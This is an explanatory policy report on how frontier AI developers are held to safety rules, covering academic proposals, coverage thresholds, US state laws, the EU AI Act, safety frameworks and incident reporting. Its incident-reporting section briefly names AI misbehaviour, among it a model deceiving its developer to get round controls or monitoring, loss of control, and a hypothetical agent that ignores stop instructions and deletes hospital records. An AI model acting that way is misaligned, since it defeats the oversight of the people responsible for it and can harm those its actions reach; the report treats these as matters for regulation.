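# Enforcing safety rules on frontier AI developers: academic proposals and the labs' own oversight bodies

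## What enforcement means for frontier AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks for a user. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, researchers in law, economics and computer science have proposed ways to make these companies follow safety rules, and since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws that resemble some of the proposals. Enforcement here means whatever makes a company follow a rule that it would sometimes rather not follow. It requires both that someone notices a breach and that the company suffers a consequence for it.

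Noticing a violation is the harder part of enforcement. The developer holds the model, the test results and most of the people who can interpret them, and even it may not know what a new model can do until someone tests it thoroughly. In the United States, the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines new models before release because the leading developers have agreed to let it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The White House briefly considered government review of such models before release, but the order it issued in June lets companies choose whether to offer early access.

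In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say lawmakers face an evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in poor rules, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. They describe California's answer as letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it, and giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. Much then depends on verification, but the legislature was cautious about requiring it. It added compulsory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before passing the bill.

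### Terms in the laws

Lawmakers need a more precise test than "most capable", so California defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A *large* frontier developer is one whose corporate group also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both definitions appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws. New York and Illinois use the same numbers. Only a handful of models have passed the computing threshold so far, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

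A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, for instance by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The major developers were writing safety frameworks before any state required them. The California legislature acknowledged this when it made the frameworks compulsory for large developers, explaining that not every company was reporting consistently or fully enough.

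A supervisory authority is a public body that can investigate a developer and penalise it or order it to change its conduct. Banking regulators are the familiar model, and New York has placed its new office for frontier AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services. California has split the work between its emergency services agency, which receives the reports, and the Attorney General, who alone can sue for a penalty.

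### Standards, visibility and compliance

The academic discussion starts from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. It bases its case on three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, either in training or after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools. Safeguards against misuse can fail because some users keep looking for ways round them. Models can also spread beyond their developer's control. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model (the learned numbers that make a model work) with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. If a model with dangerous capabilities spread in this way, a fine for the developer would come too late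 to prevent harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* therefore calls for rules that cover training and release as well as use.

The paper divides such a regime into three building blocks. The first is a process in which companies, academics and consumer representatives would help write safety standards that could later become law. At a minimum, the standards would require developers to test each model for dangerous capabilities and for whether it reliably does what its developer and users intend. Outside experts would also examine the model, and the results would determine whether and how the company releases it. For example, an assistant that can answer school biology questions would need no extra restrictions, but one that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it.

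The next building block, regulatory visibility, means that officials can see what is going on inside the companies, through disclosure duties, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. These measures also carry a risk, because a regulator's files on frontier models would be worth stealing, so the paper recommends that officials collect only what they clearly need.

Compliance, the remaining building block, depends on the other two. To penalise a company, an official needs a standard to judge its conduct against and a way to find out what it did.

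### The ladder of compliance tools

Anderljung and colleagues describe three tools of increasing strictness for securing compliance. The mildest is self-regulation with certification, in which companies voluntarily adopt a standard and an industry body or private assessor certifies that they meet it. Governments can encourage this at once, and it builds up assessors and habits that a stricter regime can use later. Anderljung and colleagues still expect it to fall short for frontier models. A company that leaves a voluntary scheme loses a certificate and perhaps some customers, and under enough commercial pressure it may accept that loss.

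A supervisory authority with the power to impose sanctions goes further. The law makes the standard binding and lets the authority demand information, inspect sites and require audits. When the authority finds a breach, it can publish the company's name, as financial regulators in the United States and Europe do in cases of insider trading. It can also fine the company or, in very bad cases, shut it out of the market. Individuals can face sanctions too. The US securities regulator, for example, can bar a person from serving as a director of a listed company. The paper's example of conduct that might deserve the harshest treatment is a developer defying a regulator's explicit instructions by repeatedly releasing models that help cybercriminals cause billions of dollars in damage. This kind of enforcement is *ex post*, meaning that the authority acts after the breach.

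Licensing is *ex ante*, meaning that a developer needs government permission before it releases a frontier model, and possibly before it trains one, because a model can be stolen before release. Airlines, drug makers and banks already face similar rules. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might well burden developers more than the danger justified.

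They attach conditions to the stricter tools. The standards must be good enough to enforce. Methods for testing models were immature in 2023, and a government that writes an untried method into law may find it hard to replace. The regulator also needs staff who understand the technology about as well as the companies' engineers do. Otherwise it will rely on the companies for information and may end up serving their interests, which the literature calls regulatory capture. The authors' remedies include waiting periods before former officials may work for the firms they regulated, rotation of posts, and independent expert advice. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on new entrants than on large companies, and licences can entrench the companies that already hold them, so the authors suggest subsidies for smaller organisations and clear exemptions for models with no reasonable probability of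 being dangerous.

Capture is a fair worry about this literature too. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the white paper's authors, and Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in their own summary of it, call readers' suspicion about this "healthy". One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives incident reports, and one adviser to OpenAI. These ties do not refute anyone's argument. But a company's support for licensing is hard to interpret, because licensing would cost the big developers money and also keep rivals out. The moves also suggest that few people know the subject well enough to regulate it, which is the authors' own point about staff.

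In an early reply, Helen Toner and Timothy Fist accepted much of the analysis but proposed a different order of steps. (Toner then sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and Fist was a co-author of the white paper.) Reporting on workshops they helped to run in the summer of 2023, they judged that governments were ready to improve their own visibility into AI development but not yet ready for much else. They favoured a registry in which developers would tell a regulator, in confidence, how much computing power a model had used, how it had scored on tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions were in place. They thought mandatory assessments before release were premature, since experts had not agreed on a set of tests. Developers could begin by reporting the tests they already ran, and regulators could turn the good ones into requirements over time. They also thought that agencies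 lacked the capacity to administer licences for training, and that licensing might push developers into building systems just outside the rules.

The laws that followed resemble this advice much more than the top of the ladder. CSIS compared six state bills with the European code and two voluntary schemes, up to June 2026, and found that the strictest American proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, had become law. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed the best-known of the strict bills, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends the lighter approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

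That is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, but this approach leaves out the standards that Anderljung and colleagues had included. California fixes the topics that a safety framework must cover, lets each large developer decide what to promise on them, and penalises developers that break their promises. A company can therefore limit its exposure to penalties by promising little. Publication helps somewhat, because journalists, researchers and competitors can see when a framework is weak, but they can't order the company to write a better one.

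### Why oversight inside the company counts

A developer's board of directors, as well as a regulator, can hold the developer to its rules. Every corporation has a board, a small group normally chosen by shareholders, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Boards usually pass specialised work to committees of a few directors each, such as an audit committee, which oversees the accounts, and a risk committee, which monitors how management handles serious dangers. Directors of an ordinary company work mainly for shareholders' financial benefit. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted, directors must also weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

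A board can enforce safety rules in the full sense because it can both detect a breach and penalize it. It can call for test results that no outsider has seen, and it can hold back a release or remove an executive long before a regulator would know there was anything to investigate. But it may not use these powers, because directors get most of their information from the managers they oversee, and a delay that makes the public safer may cost the company a great deal of money.

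Lawmakers and researchers have begun to build on developers' internal oversight. Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers set up internal audit, a unit that tests the company's own risk management. California requires a large developer's safety framework to describe the internal governance practices that will ensure the company carries it out. The company must also give employees who assess or manage safety risks an anonymous channel for warnings, and share those warnings with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director whom the employee accuses. The version of the Illinois bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring the outside auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has made senior people responsible for them and given those people real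 authority.

### The main laws in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute. Several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports or evaluation before release, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026). The Trump administration opposes much state regulation of AI, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court. For now, the binding frontier safety rules that American developers face come from the states and, if they offer their models in Europe, from the EU.

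New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register with the state. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

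Illinois followed with its own act in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that it is the only one of the three states to require yearly outside audits. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit and framework duties begin a year after the rest of the act.

The European rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and officials can extend them to smaller models that they judge to pose a systemic risk. The European rules also cover some harms that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

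| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework that a large developer must follow |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration already open | Registration with a state office, plus safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits begin in 2028 | A yearly audit by an independent third party |
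| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enacted in 2024 | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, with a code of practice that gives the detail |

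## Deciding whom the rules bind and what counts as a breach

The dangers that justify frontier rules come from what a model can do, which nobody can measure reliably before training. Lawmakers therefore decide whom to cover by something easier to count, usually computing power or money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the usual argument for computing power, which is that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and they do so once or twice a year, so the rules leave the rest of the industry alone. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, also defends thresholds as a way to keep rules proportionate. But it warns in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comment on draft advice to California, that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete.

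### What a compute threshold misses

All three state laws start from a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. California counts the operations used in the original training run and in later changes to the model, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Those changes include fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.

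The count leaves out inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. This gap became important in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before replying. Such models do better on many tasks when they have longer to reason, and other leading developers soon adopted the method. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the thresholds it reviewed counts inference. It also lists ways to reach frontier capabilities with less training, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

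The threshold will also cover more models than lawmakers had in mind as computing gets cheaper. Mondaq reports a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with few technical staff would then have to divide their time among many models no longer near the frontier.

Someone therefore has to keep revising the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours an updatable definition, notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. California's process is slower. An earlier version of its bill gave the Attorney General rulemaking power, but the final act has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

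Developers and regulators can also disagree about which computation to count, such as work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or the large amounts of computing power a developer may use to produce artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated computation and abandoned experiments, since a developer could otherwise keep much of its work out of the total. Checking the total is even harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

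### Revenue and spending tests

The $500 million revenue test, which determines who must publish a safety framework in all three states, exempts small companies, but also well-funded ones with nothing to sell yet. *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, a Transformer news report on the New York bill, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company, which observers believe is doing large training runs without revenue. If one of its models passed 10^26 operations, the company would have to report critical safety incidents in New York but would not have to publish a safety framework.

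New York's original bill would have closed this gap, because it covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The bill text from the New York State Senate also covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment replaced the compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

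The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. It said that tests based on training cost or computing power would fail to protect small developers. The firm invests in such companies, and Transformer found that a lobbying group the firm backs had spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

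State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright want to bring back a spending test. Their RAISE Act 2.0, introduced in late October 2026, would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the aim is to reach well-funded companies that have not released a public product. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported that the bill was still before the Senate Rules Committee in early November.

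A spending test would also miss a developer that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, or one that started from a model another company had paid to build. A new laboratory could do a good deal of training before its total spending reached $1 billion.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The spending test resembles a proposal that Ball and Ramakrishnan published through the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025. (Ball has since worked in the White House science office and joined OpenAI.) They argue for entity-based regulation, in which whether the rules apply depends on features of the company, and the rules cover its risky activities as a whole. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The threshold in New York's proposal is much lower and works out at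 about $333 million a year.

Besides the difficulty of counting operations, they object to model-based triggers because some dangers have little to do with any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even if each of them fell below the threshold. Risk can also come from a combination of models, for example if a company has a highly capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

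Lawmakers could instead apply the rules when a model has a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. They also point out that a law built around models must define what counts as a new model, even though developers constantly adjust and recombine the ones they have. They would instead have each company disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and report major decisions between these disclosures.

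They are just as critical of use-based regulation, which applies to what people do with AI, such as hiring or lending. A user can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people. Use-based rules can also reach much further than lawmakers expect. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement.

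Ball and Ramakrishnan take as their model financial regulation, in which a bank's size determines many of its duties, rather than drug regulation, in which regulators approve individual products. They think AI is closer to banking because a system that seemed safe at release can become dangerous when its developer changes something or an attacker finds a new weakness.

One objection is that companies could avoid the rules by splitting their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat closely connected companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with five to ten American firms at the frontier. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheap models made by companies well below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan maintain that the largest developers would still need special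 rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that spending is also a proxy, and a less direct one. A company can spend $1 billion on research and produce nothing dangerous, whereas the amount of training bears some relation to what a model can do. The sample clause also applies only to research aimed at abilities comparable to ordinary human thinking, and a company could dispute which of its projects have that aim. But accountants have long audited corporate spending, and no profession has comparable experience auditing training compute.

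Recent federal proposals combine the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, has higher tiers that depend on both a developer's spending and its revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) bases its description of that bill's coverage test on a policy framework Anthropic published in June.

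| Law or proposal | Who has the heavier duties | A developer it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in yearly group revenue | One that trains very large models but sells little |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Frontier developers that spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years | One that reaches the frontier cheaply |
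| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, $1 billion in AI spending over three years and $50 million in revenue | One that spends heavily but has almost no revenue |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, and either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | One with very large models that stays under both money limits |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | More than $1 billion a year in spending on general-purpose AI research | One behind the frontier whose models are still dangerous |

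An either-or test like Anthropic's is the simplest way to close the revenue gap, because a company with $2 billion to spend and no customers would meet it. The FRONTIER Act would leave that company out of its higher tiers because those tiers require both spending and revenue. Every test in the table will need revision, but a legislature can follow changes in corporate spending more easily than changes in how engineers train models.

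### Detailed rules, broad principles or the company's own promises

Once lawmakers have decided whom to cover, they have to decide what to require. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues describe a range from broad principles to detailed rules. A principle sets a goal, such as keeping AI systems safe and secure, and leaves the method to the company. A rule prescribes specific conduct, such as testing for dangerous capabilities under a set procedure. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but a regulator must do more work to show a violation.

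Schuett and colleagues propose that regulators start with principles, closely monitor how developers apply them, and move towards rules as safety practices mature. They reason that the risks are still poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent better safeguards. They also urge governments to build up regulators' expertise quickly, because a principle means little if only the company can interpret it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, recommends the same starting point.

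A duty of care, the broadest kind of principle, requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm. SB 1047 would have created one for critical harms, and Senate negotiators want another in the federal bill described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company cannot reduce this duty by writing itself an easy policy. The drawback is that developers may not learn what counts as reasonable until a court rules on it, possibly after serious harm.

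*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that a regulator replace each company's own risk categories with a common scale, illustrated by examples of what a model can do. On a sample scale for autonomy, a model reaches level 3 if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and level 4 if it can automate all AI research at a competitive cost. Each level would trigger fixed requirements. A developer could not release a level 3 model without safeguards that reduced the risk to medium. If the developer expected a model to reach level 4 before the next round of tests, it would have to put stronger safeguards in place or stop developing the model.

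The precedent is bank stress testing, in which a bank estimates whether it could survive a recession. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose their own scenarios. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied common scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to calculate the results. A similar system for AI would let developers choose their methods but not the standard for passing.

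A common scale would make companies easier to compare, but applying it would still require judgement. Ayobami's scale also covers any unlisted task of equal complexity or consequence, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about which tasks those are. The regulator would also have to keep adding examples as models learned to do unlisted tasks.

California took a middle course by specifying which topics a company's safety framework must cover but not what the company must promise on them. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the topics include how the company reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to critical safety incidents.

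### Which promises can be enforced

A promise is enforceable if it specifies an action, a measurable trigger, a deadline and a responsible person, and if keeping it leaves a record that an outsider can check. Without a measurable trigger, for example, a company can always say it isn't time to act yet.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a promise that passes the test of whether an outsider could catch a breach. Since its February 2026 revision, the policy has committed the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The required action is publication, and the schedule sets both the trigger and the deadline. A Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy, and anyone can see whether a report has appeared. Passing the test does not guarantee good reports, since the company could publish a poor one on time.

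The early 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which Ayobami examines, lacks a clear trigger. It rates a model as high risk if the model gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe without making one possible, and as critical if it would "uniquely enable" one. Neither phrase has a number or an agreed test attached. If officials believed that Meta had underrated a model, they would have to prove that the uplift was significant, largely from tests that Meta had designed and run.

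Ayobami's level 3 rule is better because it has a clearer trigger, a required action and a natural deadline, the day of release. It still needs a named person, and its record would have to come from the reports and outside audits that the paper proposes separately.

Lawmakers can require developers to put their promises in an enforceable form. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a version of the law from before the March 2026 amendment. That version required a developer to state its safety requirements specifically enough that others could easily tell whether it had followed them, and to name the senior staff responsible for compliance.

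### Trust but verify, and the incentive to promise less

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), by Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for expert advice after vetoing SB 1047. The report based its recommendations on "trust but verify", in which the state relies on developers' expertise but checks what they tell it. A California State Assembly analysis described the resulting bill as a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

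In their later Carnegie report on California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the main choices still open include which companies to cover, how to sort incident reports and how detailed safety frameworks should be. They expect early decisions on these points to shape California's approach for years. The more detailed a framework is, the more an inspector can verify. An inspector can check whether a company ran a particular test before release, but can do much less with a promise to test "as appropriate".

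Companies have a reason to prefer vaguer promises. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that enforcement will reward frameworks written to minimise findings of non-compliance, whether or not they reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose one developer promises to withhold every new model until outside experts have tested it, while another promises to consider outside testing. If both release a model without such testing, only the first has broken its promise and faces a penalty. California lets the first developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

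Some frameworks had escape clauses before the state laws existed. Ayobami cites a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from early 2025, that let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached or approached a dangerous capability without adequate protection.

The February 2026 revision went further by dropping Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model. It also separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. These changes weakened the policy's central commitment, although the same revision introduced the regular risk reports.

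It is much less clear that fear of penalties caused Anthropic to revise its scaling policy. Anthropic said that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. It described the scaling policy as voluntary and had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law. Competition therefore explains the revision at least as well as legal exposure does.

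The separate document may be more telling, because a company that keeps its legal commitments in one document and its ambitions in another can change the second with little legal risk. According to Mondaq, OpenAI also released a Frontier Governance Framework, expressly designed to match the three states' requirements, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Writing frameworks to match the law may help companies that had promised little to catch up, but it also makes it easy for the others to do no more than the law requires.

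The obvious remedy is for government to set a minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked Senate leaders in September for binding standards written by government instead of companies. In November, Newsom's advisers recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

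A minimum would stop a developer from escaping its duties by promising almost nothing. But the FRONTIER Act would also require developers to comply with everything else in their frameworks, so a company that promised more than the minimum would still take on extra legal risk.

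## Getting information out: incident reports and whistleblowers

Lawmakers have two main ways to get evidence of a breach out of a company. They can require developers to report serious incidents, and they can protect employees who warn of a danger or breach the company has not disclosed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended both, partly because even a well-designed safety policy won't prevent every harm.

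### Learning from mistakes or punishing them

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and dams, to see what AI policy could borrow. They found that a reporting system usually serves either safety learning (working out why something went wrong so that it doesn't happen again) or accountability (making someone answer for the harm). People are more open about their own mistakes when reporting to a body that cannot fine them, so a regulator with the power to fine may receive few voluntary reports. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

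Aviation is the usual model for learning from incidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and technicians. NASA runs the best-known confidential system and removes names before sharing a report. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional breach if the person reported it promptly. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a confidential hub for AI incidents, modelled partly on the FAA's systems, which the federal standards agency, NIST, would probably run.

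The comparison with aviation has limits. Leaving names out of a report protects the pilot who sent it because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft for many airlines, but so few companies train frontier models that a reader could often guess which one an anonymous report described. Aviation's voluntary programmes also work alongside a regulator that can ground aircraft, and AI has no equivalent to rely on when a company doesn't report.

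In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, propose combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from citizens. Frase's *AI Incident Collection* sets out the trade-offs between these kinds of reporting. The argument for using several is that different people see different parts of a problem. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff added useful detail to reports that someone else had already filed.

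AI developers also depend on outsiders to notice failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. California's law lets the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

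### What counts as an incident

A reporting law depends heavily on how it defines an incident, because a company that decides an event falls outside the definition has no deadline to meet. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on what that definition should be. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that develops policy standards, counts only events that led to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights.

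California uses the term "critical safety incident", and the statute in the AGORA archive lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

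Only the clause on deception covers events in which nobody has yet come to harm. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing two days before the legislative session ended, lists changes the bill's backers made to satisfy opponents, including limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm. As a result, if thieves steal the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the company has no duty to report the theft under the law's first clause until someone is hurt, and by then the thieves may have copied the model many times.

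New York's final RAISE Act adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Illinois act also uses California's definition.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, and the definition covers rights violations, which the American laws do not. But it too depends mainly on harm that has already happened.

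### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim place it near the end of a sequence that starts with a hazard, meaning a flaw in the system. An AI agent that sometimes ignores instructions to stop has such a flaw, and giving it control of a hospital's records means the flaw could cause harm. If the agent starts deleting records, the event is a near miss if an employee cuts off its access in time and a harmful incident if nobody notices.

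High-risk industries with long experience of managing safety routinely record near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing this in AI. Dixon and Frase propose requiring AI companies to report near misses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, summarise a comparison of the rules in California and the EU. It found that neither requires this, and that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report alone.

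Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the EU, and found similar gaps. Only 22% of the provisions they recorded on general-purpose AI were in binding law. Reporting duties mostly ran through channels that governments had built for other purposes, and fell more on the businesses that deploy AI than on the companies that train the models. A hospital or bank may therefore have to report an AI system's failure even though the developer, which could fix the underlying model, has no duty to report.

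The main argument against requiring developers to report near misses is that there would be too many reports. A developer that tests its models hard will often see them misbehave, and a small state office could not read a report on every case. The requirement might also discourage developers from looking for problems, since those that looked hardest would have the most to report.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) propose requiring companies to report events that are likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Companies could combine less urgent cases into periodic reports with identifying details removed. An agency could adjust the list of reportable events, since some will stop being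 informative once people understand them.

"Unexpected" is also imprecise, and developers would argue about its meaning. But a company that filed a mistaken report under this proposal would only have filled out a short form. Under the present laws, a developer must judge whether an event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk before it has any duty to tell the officials who are supposed to help make that judgment.

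### Who must report, and by when

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident, as California defines it | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets deadlines that include 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm |
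| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise |

California's incident-reporting duty covers every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold, but only large developers face a penalty for failing to report. In an emergency, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

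The two European duties are easy to confuse because both use the term "serious incident". Article 55 covers the models themselves, and reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises those models. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those reports go to national market surveillance authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). A company that trained a frontier model and also sold a hiring tool built on it could have both duties. The Commission has issued a separate reporting template for each. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, in the template for general-purpose models, the Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

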